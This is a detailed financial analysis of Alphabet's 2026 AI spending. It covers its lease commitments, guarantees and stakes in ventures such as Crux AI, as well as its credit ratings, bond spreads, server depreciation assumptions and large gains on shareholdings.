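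An estimate of 2% could be reasonable for each tenant and still be a poor guide to the worst case. If one tenant fails while computing is scarce, Alphabet can take over the lease and use the building itself or sublet it. Alphabet might even have welcomed this in 2026, when Google could not supply all the computing its customers wanted. If demand for AI falls sharply, several tenants could fail together, leaving Alphabet with buildings it has little use for and few companies to sublet to.

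### Meta's Hyperion and Google's Crux AI

Critics of off-balance-sheet funding often mean the use of a special-purpose company, which exists to own and finance a single project. The best-known case is Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana. A joint venture builds and owns the campus, and Meta rents it. An article on the brokerage site Longport explains that the campus stays off Meta's balance sheet because Meta holds only a minority stake in the venture.

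Moody's quoted the terms from Meta's filings. The leases start in 2029 and commit Meta to about $12.3 billion over four years, with options to stay for up to 20 years. Meta also guarantees the value of the buildings for the first 16 years of operations, up to an amount that starts at $28 billion and falls over time. At the end of 2025, Meta considered a payout not probable and recorded no liability for it.

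At a 5% discount rate, the four years of rent will add about $10.9 billion to Meta's liabilities in 2029. If Meta were certain to stay for 20 years at the same rent, the figure would be $38.3 billion. Critics object that Meta will record less than a third of the larger figure when the leases start, even though it can use the campus for two decades and bears much of the risk that the campus will lose value.

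Meta's position depends on how uncertain renewal is. If the guaranteed amount had fallen to $25 billion after four years and the buildings were worth $15 billion, Meta would owe $10 billion if it left, more than three years' rent. That is a strong reason to stay, which makes renewal more certain. But if Meta renewed, it would have to pay to refill the campus with new chips. Moody's accepted that companies could justifiably call such renewals less than reasonably certain.

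Alphabet has used parts of this structure, renting data centres from special-purpose companies and guaranteeing payments connected with others. US rules require a company to include such an entity's debts in its own accounts if it directs the activities that most affect the entity's results and has a significant stake in those results. Alphabet has concluded that it does not direct those activities at these companies, so it leaves out their debts. It does direct Intersect, the energy developer it bought in March, and took about $1.2 billion of Intersect's debt onto its own balance sheet. Alphabet mentions no residual value guarantee like Meta's in its June note on leases.

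The closest parallel is Crux AI, a cloud company owned by the investment firm Blackstone and Google, which holds a minority stake. *Blackstone-Backed Crux AI Seeks to Raise Its Google TPU Loan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the partners announced the venture in May 2026 with an initial $5 billion of equity, and that it started operating under the Crux name in September. Campbell's *Inside Blackstone's Bid to Rule Over AI Financing* describes the $5 billion as Blackstone's spending on 500 megawatts' worth of TPUs, but it was probably only the owners' share of the cost. Ten banks agreed to provide another $22 billion, according to BFM Bourse's *Blackstone et Alphabet obtiennent 22 milliards de dollars pour financer Crux AI*.

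The chips and Crux's customer contracts secure the loan. By the end of November, Crux was asking to increase the loan to as much as $29 billion, which would be nearly six times the initial equity. Crux had not yet brought any of the computing capacity online.

Meta is a tenant in Hyperion, whereas Google is a supplier to Crux, which buys its chips and sells computing to other companies. Alphabet is therefore not using Crux to move its own data centres off its balance sheet. But it owns part of Crux, has promised $10.0 billion of backstops for it and counts a $16.8 billion contract with it among its future revenue. If Crux ran into trouble, Alphabet could lose money on its stake, lose the contract revenue and have to pay under the backstops.

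### How much Alphabet could get out of

Moody's did not accuse the companies of hiding anything. David Gonzales, an analyst who co-wrote its report, told Lichtenberg that they had not avoided a liability through structuring, since "they have not yet received the services to trigger this liability". The Next Web also noted that the arrangements are proper and disclosed. Alphabet reports its leases that have not yet started, its purchase commitments and the most it could owe under its guarantees in the notes to its accounts.

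Alphabet doesn't name the tenants whose rent it guarantees, so an investor cannot judge how likely those tenants are to fail. Its June note on leases gave a year-by-year payment schedule for leases that had started, but only a single total for the much larger group that had not.

Alphabet has limited ability to cancel these commitments. It describes the lease terms as non-cancellable. Its energy contracts generally require it to pay for a minimum amount of power, even if it goes unused, and carry substantial termination fees. The backstops are more flexible. Alphabet can end some of them early by making a payment, which cash or shares from the other party may partly offset. Its maximum exposure under the backstops also shrinks as tenants pay their rent.

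Subletting offers more protection, at least while AI computing is scarce. If Alphabet no longer needed a building it leased for $1 billion a year but could sublet it for $800 million, it would lose only $200 million a year. But some of its leases will not begin until 2031, and nobody knows what rents will be then.

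## Credit ratings and the price of Alphabet's debt

Rating agencies can count leases and guarantees as debt even where accounting rules do not. In February 2026, S&P Global Ratings and Moody's both placed Alphabet near the top of their scales, and as far as public reports show, neither had changed its rating or outlook by early December. Meanwhile, the extra yield investors demanded on Alphabet's 40-year dollar notes over US government bonds rose from 0.95 percentage points in February to 1.3 points on the notes it sold in August.

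### How an agency reaches a rating

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to pay its debts in full and on time. S&P's scale starts at AAA, followed by AA+, AA, AA− and A+. BBB− is the lowest "investment grade" rating, and investors call anything below it junk. Moody's equivalent scale starts with Aaa, Aa1 and Aa2.

Analysts at a credit rating agency first judge how strong a company's market position is, how steady its profits are and what could threaten them. They then compare its debt with its earnings, usually through net leverage, which is net debt divided by a year's EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation). A company with $150 billion of debt, $90 billion of cash and $100 billion of EBITDA has net leverage of 0.6x. The agency adjusts these figures, for example by adding leases to debt, and forecasts them for the next few years. It often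 publishes a trigger, a level of leverage at which it could lower the rating. A committee makes the final decision, so crossing the trigger doesn't automatically lead to a downgrade.

An outlook shows which way the rating might move. A negative outlook means the agency sees a real chance of a downgrade, typically within two years.

In 2026, S&P cut Oracle's credit rating from BBB to BBB−, based more on a forecast than on any past failure to manage its debt. S&P expected Oracle's adjusted leverage to reach about 4.5x in fiscal 2027, above the 4x trigger for a downgrade, PPC Land reported.

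### What S&P and Moody's thought of Alphabet

S&P raised Alphabet from AA to AA+ in February 2017. S&P Global Ratings' *Alphabet Inc. Upgraded To 'AA+' On Continued Strong Operating Performance* (2017) attributed the upgrade to the company's results and its conservative financial policy. S&P Global Ratings' *Alphabet Inc* (2019) stated that S&P could lower the rating if leverage stayed above 1x, a trigger that still applied in 2026. At the time, S&P thought that only an acquisition or a change in financial policy could raise leverage that far, and it did not list building data centres as a possible cause.

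By December 2024, S&P Global Ratings considered AI spending a risk for Alphabet, alongside regulation and the company's dependence on advertising (*Alphabet Inc*, 2024). It listed Alphabet's strengths as its position in search and video advertising, its engineers, its record of growth and high margins, and its large net cash balance.

At the February 2026 bond sale, S&P affirmed Alphabet's AA+ rating with a stable outlook and estimated that the company could add more than $200 billion of net debt before reaching 1x. Moody's rated the notes Aa2, citing Alphabet's dominance in search, YouTube, Android and digital advertising, according to Fintool's *Alphabet Launches $15 Billion Bond Sale to Fund AI Buildout* (2026). Aa2 corresponds to AA, one step below S&P's rating, although Fintool called the two equivalent. Moody's still had a stable outlook on Alphabet two weeks later, when it published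 its warning about leases.

S&P kept Alphabet's rating at AA+ with a stable outlook in its review after the first quarter, according to The DESK's *Ratings & Analysis* (2026). Nangle's *Are credit rating agencies getting fed up with hyperscalers?* (2026) reports that Alphabet was still rated AA+ in early September and had an unusual amount of room before a downgrade; other hyperscalers fared less well.

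| Company | S&P rating | Latest reported position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | AAA | Stable outlook after the first quarter; trigger at about 1x |
| Alphabet | AA+ | Stable outlook after the first quarter; most room in September |
| Amazon | AA | On course in September to pass its trigger by 2027 |
| Meta | AA− | Outlook cut from stable to negative on 30 October |
| Oracle | BBB− | Cut from BBB; next trigger at 4.5x, where it would become junk |

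S&P expected Meta's leverage to rise from about 0.1x in 2025 to more than 1x in 2027, and its capital expenditure to exceed $225 billion that year. It also thought Meta had fewer ways than its peers to earn money from AI, according to IANS's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026). Alphabet has an advantage here because it rents computing capacity to other companies through Google Cloud, while Meta uses most of its capacity itself.

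### Testing the $200 billion

S&P's $200 billion figure is how much Alphabet's net debt can rise from its starting point, not how much total debt Alphabet may have. That starting point was below zero because Alphabet had more cash than debt.

S&P Global Ratings had already used the same figure in April 2025, in *Alphabet Inc.'s Proposed Senior Unsecured Notes Rated 'AA+'* (2025), which put Alphabet's cash at $95.3 billion and its debt at $14 billion. Alphabet could therefore spend its net cash of about $81 billion and then borrow at least another $119 billion. Since 1x means net debt equals a year's EBITDA, S&P must have put EBITDA at $119 billion or more. The Information applied S&P's method and calculated that Alphabet, Amazon and Meta could each borrow close to $200 billion more.

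In the first half of 2026, Alphabet's operating income and depreciation came to about $94 billion, or $188 billion at a yearly rate. S&P's EBITDA figure is probably higher, because it normally adds back the cost of paying staff in shares. Alphabet had $142.3 billion of net cash in June, so it could have borrowed and spent about $330 billion before its net debt reached 1x EBITDA, far more than in February.

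Most of that improvement came from Alphabet's SpaceX shares. A cautious lender would leave them out, partly because share prices move. S&P also counts SpaceX as one of the six large hyperscalers, so the shares would probably fall when demand for AI computing is weak and investors are nervous, which is also when Alphabet would need the money.

The next table lists the measures from most generous to strictest. The September column uses third-quarter earnings at a yearly rate ($196 billion) and assumes that net cash, excluding shareholdings, fell by about $5 billion during the quarter.

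| Room before net leverage reaches 1x, in billions of dollars | June 2026 | September 2026 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Counting cash, bonds and marketable shares | 330 | 325 |
| Without the shares | 243 | 245 |
| Also counting leases that have started as debt | 223 | 225 |
| Also counting signed leases that have not started | 160 | 130 |
| Also counting every guarantee at its maximum | 110 | 60 |

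(Leases that have not started are discounted at 5% a year. The September column uses June's figure for leases that have started.)

The third row is probably closest to how an agency would normally measure debt. By that measure, S&P's estimate of over $200 billion still held in September, after seven months of heavy borrowing, because higher earnings and $62 billion of new shares had made up for the spending.

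The last two rows are too pessimistic as forecasts. The leased data centres should bring in revenue once they open, and the earnings figure includes none of it. Alphabet would owe the maximum on its guarantees only if every tenant and supplier failed. But these rows show where Alphabet's position is changing fastest. Between June and September, the room on the strictest measure fell by almost half, while the room on the ordinary measure hardly changed.

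After the first quarter, S&P said it was adding obligations "that behave like debt" to the hyperscalers' reported debt and assessing each guarantee separately. In an October opinion on a data-centre deal, quoted by the bond-market publication IFR, S&P made no adjustment for a residual value guarantee because an independent appraisal valued the building well above the guaranteed amount, which is reasonable only while that appraisal remains valid. IFR did not expect Moody's tougher view of leases to threaten Alphabet's rating soon.

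KBRA measured the whole group with leases included, and six of its seven companies had leverage below 1.5x.

### How quickly the room could disappear

S&P's trigger depends on its forecasts, which worsened during 2026. After the first quarter, it expected the five largest cloud companies to spend about $750 billion on capex that year and $1 trillion in 2029, with cash flow starting to recover in 2027 or 2028. By late August, it expected spending to pass $1.3 trillion by 2027 (S&P Global Ratings, *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027*, 2026). It also expected free operating cash flow to be negative at every company in the group in both 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. The later forecast includes SpaceX, but adding one company cannot explain the whole change.

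By a rough calculation, Alphabet's operating cash flow could fall about $100 billion short of covering its capex and dividends in 2027. This assumes that capex reaches $300 billion, the unconfirmed figure that circulated after its third-quarter results, and that operating cash flow grows by 13% to about $210 billion. One such year would use less than half of the $225 billion of room in the third row of the table. Two would use nearly all of it if EBITDA didn't grow. If EBITDA grew by 20% a year, it would add about $86 billion of room over the two years, and Alphabet would stay well below 1x.

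Alphabet's rating therefore depends on whether AI spending raises earnings, and S&P has little direct evidence on that. Nangle pointed out that the hyperscalers don't tell S&P their return on AI, although agencies usually see much private information. S&P assumes that the investments work out, generally with revenue growing faster and capex growth slowing in 2028. An AA+ rating is good evidence that Alphabet can afford its debts if S&P's forecast is roughly right, but it does little to show that the forecast is right.

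A one-step downgrade would do Alphabet limited damage. It would be rated AA, like Amazon, and the interest on its existing fixed-rate notes would not change. If the downgrade added a tenth of a percentage point to the interest rate on its next $100 billion of borrowing, Alphabet would pay an extra $100 million a year. One more step down would take Oracle to junk status, and many funds are not allowed to hold junk bonds.

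### What investors charged

In February, the spread Alphabet paid rose with each longer maturity. MNI's *PIPELINE* (2026) lists the spreads for all seven maturities, including 0.63 points for ten years and 0.83 points for 30 years. Readers can compare the other five maturities with August's notes using the coupons in The DESK's *Alphabet leads August issuance race* (2026).

| Maturity | February spread (points) | February coupon | August coupon | Rise in coupon (points) |
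|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.27 | 3.700% | 4.625% | 0.925 |
| 5 years | 0.43 | 4.100% | 4.875% | 0.775 |
| 7 years | 0.53 | 4.400% | 5.200% | 0.800 |
| 20 years | 0.75 | 5.500% | 6.250% | 0.750 |
| 40 years | 0.95 | 5.750% | 6.500% | 0.750 |

Of the 0.75-point rise in the coupon on Alphabet's 40-year notes between February and August, about 0.4 points came from higher government yields, which were not specific to Alphabet, and 0.35 came from a wider spread. The US government sells no 40-year bonds, so banks compare 40-year company notes with 30-year Treasuries. Subtracting the spread from the coupon gives a Treasury yield of about 4.8% in February and 5.2% in August. The August figure matches the yield that *Big Tech's AI Borrowing Binge Hits Record Levels* (Prior, 2026) reported that week. On $2.5 billion of notes, the wider spread costs Alphabet an extra $8.75 million a year.

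Dina reported that the banks first offered the 40-year notes at a spread of 1.55 percentage points, then cut it to 1.3 after orders came in. They had made the same quarter-point cut in February, but from a different starting spread.

By early November, Alphabet's five-year notes from February yielded about 5.3%, which was 1.2 points more than at their sale and about 0.4 points more than on the five-year notes sold in August. Reports of November's bond sales did not give spreads, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from government yields, but Kitson noted that doubts about returns on AI had recently pushed down technology bond prices.

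Another measure is the price of credit default swaps, in which the buyer pays a yearly premium and the seller covers the loss if a named borrower defaults. Premiums for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Oracle, Nvidia, Broadcom and SpaceX reached records in late July, according to fnnews' *Big Techs Sink Under Debt in the 'AI Bonanza'* (2026), which cited the Financial Times. Alphabet's premium set another record on 20 November, the Taiwanese financial news site cnyes reported. That day, the premium for CoreWeave, a much weaker company that rents out AI computing, rose to about 12.3 percentage points a year, which implies a more than 65% chance of default within five years. Alphabet's record premium is almost certainly a small fraction of CoreWeave's.

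Other hyperscalers' bonds also weakened over the summer. Spreads on SpaceX's bonds widened, and investors showed little interest in one of Meta's data-centre deals. The August order book suggested that demand had returned for the strongest borrowers, but the recovery did not last. *Wackelt der KI-Boom?* (2026), a German report from 1 December, described a bond deal linked to Alphabet that had to be cut by a billion because demand was weak.

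### Doubt, supply and limits on lending

Investors might ask for a wider spread because they think Alphabet is more likely to default, because too many similar bonds are on sale, or because they already own as much Alphabet debt as their rules allow. The spread combines these effects, but some evidence helps to separate them.

Fear of default can explain only part of the spread on Alphabet's debt. In February the five-year notes paid a spread of 0.43 percentage points. If lenders expected to recover 40% of their money after a default, that spread would cover a default risk of about 0.7% a year, or roughly 3.5% over five years. Historically, well under 1% of companies rated AA have defaulted within five years. So even before the summer, most of Alphabet's spread compensated investors for something else, such as the risk that the bond's price would fall before they wanted to sell.

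The most visible change is in the amount of debt sold. Five hyperscalers sold an average of $28 billion of US bonds a year between 2020 and 2024, according to Fintool, and $121 billion in 2025. Prior wrote that the $194 billion sold in the first seven months of 2026 was nearly twice the total for all of 2025, whereas Dina compared it only with the same months a year earlier. Prior's comparison is more plausible because several of the largest sales of 2025 came in the autumn. US technology companies accounted for 19% of the debt that non-financial companies sold worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, more than any other sector.

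Investors have limited new money for bonds. To hold more debt from one industry, they must hold less of something else, and they want a higher yield for doing so. Expected bond sales also affect yields. Nangle reported that S&P expects the six largest hyperscalers to spend more than $7 trillion in the five years to 2030, so investors can expect many more bonds.

Limits on lending to a single borrower work differently, because they would raise Alphabet's costs even if no other technology company borrowed. A $50 billion fund that may put at most 2% of its money into any one company, for example, could lend Alphabet no more than $1 billion. If it owned 1% of Alphabet's notes at the end of 2024, it held about $120 million. To keep the same share in June 2026, it would have needed just over $1 billion. The fund would have reached its limit without changing its opinion of Alphabet, and Alphabet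 would have had to find another buyer.

The August sale makes it possible to roughly separate these causes. The banks first offered yields up to 0.4 percentage points above those on Alphabet's existing bonds, according to Outlook Business' *Alphabet is seeking to raise up to $25 billion* (2026). Old and new Alphabet bonds of similar maturity carry practically the same risk of default, so doubt about Alphabet's ability to repay cannot explain the difference. The extra yield compensates investors who already own many Alphabet bonds for buying $25 billion more at once.

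If the 40-year note started with the full 0.4-point gap, about 0.15 points remained after the banks cut the spread by 0.25. That would account for nearly half of the 0.35-point widening since February. The other 0.2 points would be a fall in the value of Alphabet's existing bonds relative to Treasuries. The spread on its 100-year sterling bond had widened by about the same amount in July. This must partly reflect doubt, since it followed Alphabet's larger spending plan and its first quarter of negative free cash flow, and partly expected supply, because more spending means more bonds.

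The record swap premiums suggest that the doubt was real but not mainly about Alphabet. Heavy bond issuance affects swaps less than it affects bonds, so it is a weaker explanation for the rise in premiums, although banks that lend to AI projects may buy swaps for protection and push premiums up. Premiums for seven companies, including two chip companies, reached records together in July, which points to worries about AI investment in general. The evidence for doubts about Alphabet itself is stronger after October, when weak search growth contributed to the record fall in its shares.

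### Do the ratings and the prices agree?

Alphabet's credit rating and the price of its debt both indicate that the company is very likely to repay. If fear of default alone had caused the 0.35-point widening on the 40-year notes, investors would have raised their estimate of the yearly chance of default by about 0.6 percentage points, which adds up to roughly one chance in five over the life of the notes. A stable AA+ rating would be indefensible if the risk had risen that much. It is much more likely that most of the extra spread compensates investors for the supply of new debt, limits on how much of it they can hold, and the risk that its price will fall, none of which a rating measures.

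They agree less on how much better Alphabet is than ordinary strong companies. Thermo Fisher, a laboratory-equipment maker with a lower rating, sold bonds on the same day as Alphabet's February sale. It paid spreads of 0.47 points for five years, 0.70 for ten and 0.75 for 20, while Alphabet paid 0.43, 0.63 and 0.75. Alphabet's higher rating saved it only a few hundredths of a point on the shorter notes and nothing on the 20-year notes, when it was trying to sell more than five times as much debt.

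Alphabet's credit has weakened since early 2025, but from an exceptionally strong position. Excluding its shareholdings, it still had about $50 billion more in cash and bonds than in debt in September 2026, and it could have repaid all its borrowings with a year's earnings. The risks to its AA+ rating have changed more. In 2019 S&P saw a downgrade as possible only after a decision such as a huge acquisition, which Alphabet could choose not to make. By late 2026 Alphabet had signed leases and supply contracts for years ahead, and its rating depended much more on customers paying for the computing capacity.

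## The charge of creative accounting

Some commentary on Alphabet's 100-year bond also discussed the company's accounting. Vested Finance's *Why Does Google Need to Borrow Money for 100 Years?*, for example, argued that Google could afford its AI spending, but added a warning headed "The Creative Accounting Risk". Creative accounting usually means choosing the permitted accounting treatments that make a company look best. It can mislead investors without being fraud.

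Critics of AI companies have used similar words for different practices. Fortune (2025) reported that the economist Mark Zandi called the companies' borrowing "creative", but he was worried about the size of their debts, not their profits. DSHR (2025) discussed an article in which the journalist Jonathan Weil used the phrase "aggressive accounting" for Meta's Hyperion data centre. Neither criticism applies to the profits Alphabet reports.

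Breakingviews' *Galbraith's bezzle lurks beneath the AI frenzy* (2026) argued more broadly that investors in a boom stop checking how companies arrive at their profits. In the 1840s the British railway promoter George Hudson paid dividends out of capital. Japanese companies boosted their profits in the late 1980s by trading shares, and the telecom suppliers Nortel and Lucent boosted theirs around 2000 by lending to customers. Alphabet has a possible counterpart to each practice. It spreads the cost of its servers over six years, counts increases in the value of shares it owns as profit, and sells computing to companies it part-owns.

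Alphabet's auditors gave an unqualified opinion on its 2025 accounts, meaning they found the accounts fairly presented under US rules. They have not audited the quarterly figures for 2026. The accountant Marks thinks investors should scrutinise the AI companies and read their footnotes, but rejects comparisons with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after a major fraud.

### Six years for a server

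Until 2020, Alphabet assumed that a server would last three years. It raised this to four years in 2021 and to six in January 2023. The second change, which also covered some network equipment, cut depreciation by $3.9 billion in 2023 and added $3.0 billion to net income, about 4% of that year's total. Alphabet disclosed both amounts in its accounts.

If a company buys $100 billion of servers and depreciates them evenly over six years, its yearly expense is $16.7 billion, compared with $33.3 billion if it depreciates them over three. The total is $100 billion either way, so a longer depreciation period only delays the expense. If the company chooses six years and the servers turn out to be useless after three, it has to write off the remaining $50 billion.

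The delay matters most while spending is growing. The next table shows a company that starts with no servers and buys $100 billion of them at the start of each year.

| Billions of dollars | Depreciation over six years | Depreciation over three years | Difference in profit before tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| Year 2 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Year 3 | 50.0 | 100.0 | 50.0 |
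| Year 4 | 66.7 | 100.0 | 33.3 |
| Year 5 | 83.3 | 100.0 | 16.7 |
| Year 6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0 |

By the sixth year, the assumed life makes no difference. Alphabet's capital expenditure has grown every year since 2023, so it is still in the early rows, where an optimistic assumption raises profit most.

### Why depreciation is so far below capex

In the first half of 2026, Alphabet spent $80.6 billion on capex and recorded $13.6 billion of depreciation. Most of the suspicious-looking $67.0 billion difference is unrelated to the six-year depreciation assumption.

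Depreciation starts only when an asset is ready for use. Alphabet's assets not yet in service, mostly unfinished data centres and equipment awaiting installation, grew by $44.2 billion in those six months, to $122.8 billion. Equipment that did go into service had been depreciating for only a few months. Even if Alphabet had spent the whole $80.6 billion on servers and started using each one the day it paid for it, they would have added only about $3.4 billion of depreciation by the end of June, or $6.7 billion with a three-year life.

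The older equipment matters more. Servers and network equipment make up about 60% of Alphabet's technical infrastructure, which puts their original cost at roughly $135 billion on average over the half-year. Halving their useful life to three years would have added at most $11 billion to depreciation, leaving at least $56 billion of the $67.0 billion gap.

Alphabet will still have to record the expense, though. If the $122.8 billion of unfinished assets have the same mix as the equipment already in use, and the buildings last 25 years, they will add about $14 billion of depreciation a year once they are in service. That would raise depreciation by about half from its annualized rate of $27.2 billion in the first half of 2026.

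In the first half of 2026, Alphabet reported $1.8 billion of interest as an expense and added another $628 million to the cost of unfinished assets. Its full interest cost was therefore $2.4 billion. The $628 million will reduce profit later, as depreciation.

### How long AI chips stay useful

Michael Burry, who later compared Alphabet's century bond to Motorola's, attacked these assumptions in November 2025. He argued that Nvidia releases much better AI chips every two or three years, so the large cloud companies should have shortened the useful lives they assumed for their equipment, but had lengthened them. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and described the practice as a common kind of fraud.

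Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate their chips over four to six years because that matches their experience, and that A100 chips, introduced in 2020, were still busy and profitable. Amin Vahdat, who runs Google's AI infrastructure, said around the same time that Google's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were fully used. Both companies have an interest in showing that chips last. Their examples show only that some chips last that long, while Alphabet needs six years to be a reasonable average. Vahdat's statement also leaves out the chips that Google has already discarded.

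The evidence for very short chip lives is weaker than it looks. A post by the venture investor Tunguz collects claims that AI chips last one to three years in practice, including a remark attributed to Google architects that three years is the maximum. The post also gives a failure rate of 9% a year from Meta's training of Llama 3. At that rate, about three quarters of the chips would still work after three years and more than half after six. The short lifespans and the 9% rate can't both describe normal use, and the 9% rate at least comes from counting failures in a large system. Both also concern Nvidia-type chips, while Alphabet relies heavily on its own TPUs.

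Companies usually retire chips before they break, because newer ones are better. Suppose an old server brings in $10,000 a year and costs $2,500 in electricity and upkeep. A new server does four times as much work with the same amount of electricity. While computing is scarce, the old server still earns $7,500 a year after costs, and its owner should keep it. If competition cuts the price of computing by three quarters, the old server brings in only $2,500, which just covers its costs, and it is no longer worth running.

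A shortage of electricity has the opposite effect to a shortage of chips. If the building has power for only one of the two servers, keeping the old one means going without a new one that could bring in $40,000. Even if the new server's purchase price comes to $15,000 a year over its life, the owner earns $22,500 by switching and $7,500 by waiting. So scarcity in 2026 supports a six-year life only where Alphabet has enough power to run old and new chips side by side.

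Other large cloud companies disagree on how long servers last. In 2025, Amazon cut the estimated useful life of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. At the same time, Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half years. Tunguz also quotes the investment firm Cerno Capital, which asked whether these policies reflect real equipment lives or serve to make the spending look better.

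For Alphabet, the most that a shorter life could have cost can be estimated from the $135 billion of servers and network equipment.

| Assumed life | Extra depreciation a year, at most | Share of operating income |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $4.5 billion | 3% |
| 4 years | $11.3 billion | 7% |
| 3 years | $22.5 billion | 14% |

(Operating income is the first half of 2026 at a yearly rate, $161 billion. The true effect would be smaller, because a shorter life would leave the oldest servers with no cost left to depreciate.)

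A six-year useful life is within the accounting rules, which require management to estimate useful lives, and Alphabet disclosed the financial effect of the change. Six years is probably somewhat generous for the newest AI chips. If five years is more accurate, reported profit is slightly too high, but that would not amount to fraud. Burry's objection will matter more as the amounts grow, since Alphabet has roughly another $74 billion of servers and network equipment not yet in service, on the same 60% assumption.

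How long Alphabet's servers and network equipment actually last matters much more to bondholders than the life Alphabet assumes in its accounts. Assuming three years instead of six wouldn't change the leverage that lenders measure, because EBITDA excludes depreciation. But a shorter actual life would make Alphabet spend more cash on replacements, which EBITDA also excludes. At the prices Alphabet originally paid, replacing the equipment it had in use in June would cost about $25 billion a year if it lasts six years and $49 billion a year if it lasts three.

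### $98 billion of other income

Alphabet's net income in the second quarter of 2026 was $112.2 billion, four times as much as a year earlier. Its operating income, the profit from running the business, was $40.8 billion. Other income added $98.0 billion before tax, mainly because of $99.0 billion of gains on shares in other companies.

US accounting rules leave Alphabet little choice about how it reports changes in the value of its shares in other companies. Since 2018, companies have had to revalue most listed shares at the market price every quarter and include the change in net income, even if they sell nothing. When the rule took effect, Warren Buffett, then chief executive of Berkshire Hathaway, warned its shareholders that it would make the company's net income useless for analysis.

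Alphabet records shares in private companies at cost and revalues them when it can observe a sale of the same or similar shares, or when they lose value. Suppose it owns 10 million shares that it bought for $10 each, and a new investor buys 400,000 similar shares for $50 each, or $20 million in total. Alphabet then raises the value of its stake from $100 million to $500 million and reports a $400 million gain before tax. The method involves some judgement because new investors often get better terms, such as being repaid first if the company fails, and Alphabet uses valuation models to adjust for such differences.

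Alphabet attributed the second-quarter gains mainly to SpaceX and a private company it did not name. Fortune (2026) wrote that the gains came mostly from SpaceX, which listed its shares in June. A day earlier, Fortune (2026) had named both SpaceX and Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, and said the split between them was unclear.

The notes to Alphabet's accounts allow a rough split of its $135.9 billion of gains on shares in the first half of the year between SpaceX and companies that are still private. By December, when SpaceX was still private, Alphabet had raised the value of its private stakes by a total of $44.5 billion since buying them. By June that total was $85.7 billion, even though SpaceX had listed and no longer counted towards it. Companies still private in June must therefore have contributed at least $41 billion of the gains. SpaceX can have contributed at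 most about $94 billion, because Alphabet's whole stake in it was worth $94.1 billion. The unnamed company therefore matters a great deal, and it makes up most of the $124.3 billion of private stakes that Alphabet values in this way.

Almost none of this was cash. Alphabet's gains on shares it sold in the second quarter were $278 million. It doesn't owe tax on the remaining gains until it sells those shares, so it records the tax as a future liability.

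After tax, the gains added $77.1 billion to the quarter's record net income, or $6.26 of the $9.11 earned per share. Without them, Alphabet earned $2.85 a share. That is slightly below the $2.88 analysts had expected, although they may not have calculated it the same way.

The gains also distort total earnings for the stock market. DSHR (2026) quotes a calculation that Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia had $69.2 billion of non-operating income in the first quarter of 2026, enough to raise the combined earnings of the S&P 500 companies by about 12%. Alphabet accounted for more than half of this income, with $37.7 billion. An investor who compared share prices with earnings would have thought shares were cheaper than they were, partly because the shares of AI companies had risen.

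The effect reversed in the third quarter. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) reported that Alphabet lost $8.66 billion on its shareholdings, after gaining $10.73 billion a year earlier, and that net income fell 24% while operating income rose 30%. The loss reduced net income by $6.7 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Cloud Revenue More Than Doubles as Net Income Falls* (2026). Excluding gains and losses on shareholdings in both years, net income grew by about 25%, assuming the earlier gain was taxed at a similar rate.

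Operating income is a better guide, but one-off items affect it too. Alphabet recorded a $3.5 billion charge for a European fine in the third quarter of 2025, which lowered that quarter's profit and made growth a year later look faster. For the third quarter of 2026, it recorded a $1.0 billion charge for two other European fines. Without these charges, operating income would have grown by about 20% instead of 30%.

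Alphabet's treatment of these gains is not creative accounting, because it follows a rule the company did not choose. Alphabet also reports the gains on a separate line and published their effect on earnings per share. Quoting the $112.2 billion as a measure of Google's performance is misleading, but the information needed to correct it is easy to find. The main omission is the name of the private company. Investors can't properly judge a stake of that size if they have to learn from the press which company it is in.

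The gains don't increase the cash available to pay interest to bondholders. Alphabet's cash flow statement starts with net income and then subtracts the gains, so they don't raise operating cash flow or free cash flow. Nor do they raise EBITDA as lenders usually calculate it. They do improve any measure that compares debt with shareholders' equity. Debt rose from 11.7% of equity in December to 15.6% in June, but without the half-year's gains it would have reached nearly 19%.

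### Selling to companies that Alphabet part-owns

Anthropic is also a large customer of Google Cloud. In October 2025 it announced a deal worth tens of billions of dollars to use up to one million of Google's TPUs. According to Rijo, Alphabet's $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, in which Google has a minority stake, makes up about 3% of the $567.7 billion in future revenue that Alphabet had under contract in September.

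Suppose Alphabet buys $10 billion of new shares in an AI company, which spends the money on Google Cloud. Alphabet spends $4 billion in cash to provide the computing.

| Effect on Alphabet | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | +10 |
| Operating cash flow | +6 |
| Free cash flow, before any new capex | +6 |
| Purchase of shares, reported under investing | −10 |
| Change in Alphabet's cash | −4 |

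Alphabet has $4 billion less cash, yet its free cash flow is $6 billion higher, because free cash flow doesn't count the purchase of shares. If the sale of new shares sets a higher price for the shares Alphabet already owned, it also reports a gain on those.

Whether this is misleading depends on what the shares are worth. If they are worth $10 billion, Alphabet has in effect bought them with computing that cost it $4 billion, which is good business. If they turn out to be worthless, the revenue was Alphabet's own money coming back.

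Accounting rules deal with part of the problem. If Alphabet controlled the customer, it would have to exclude sales between them from its revenue. If it paid the customer and got nothing distinct in return, it would have to deduct the payment from revenue. Shares bought at a fair price count as something distinct, so Alphabet can report the full sale. An investor with significant influence over a customer, but not control, must also postpone part of its profit on goods the customer still holds. For example, if Alphabet made a $400 million profit on chips sold to a company it owns 30% of, it would postpone $120 million of that profit and report it gradually as the customer uses the chips.

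Lucent's experience shows the risk of financing one's own customers. It lent money to young telecom companies that then bought its equipment. When many of them failed after 2000, Lucent lost both the loans and the future sales. Anthropic is in a much stronger position than those customers were, because it has large revenue and has raised a lot of money from other investors. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the money it pays Google originally came from Google, but most of it probably did not.

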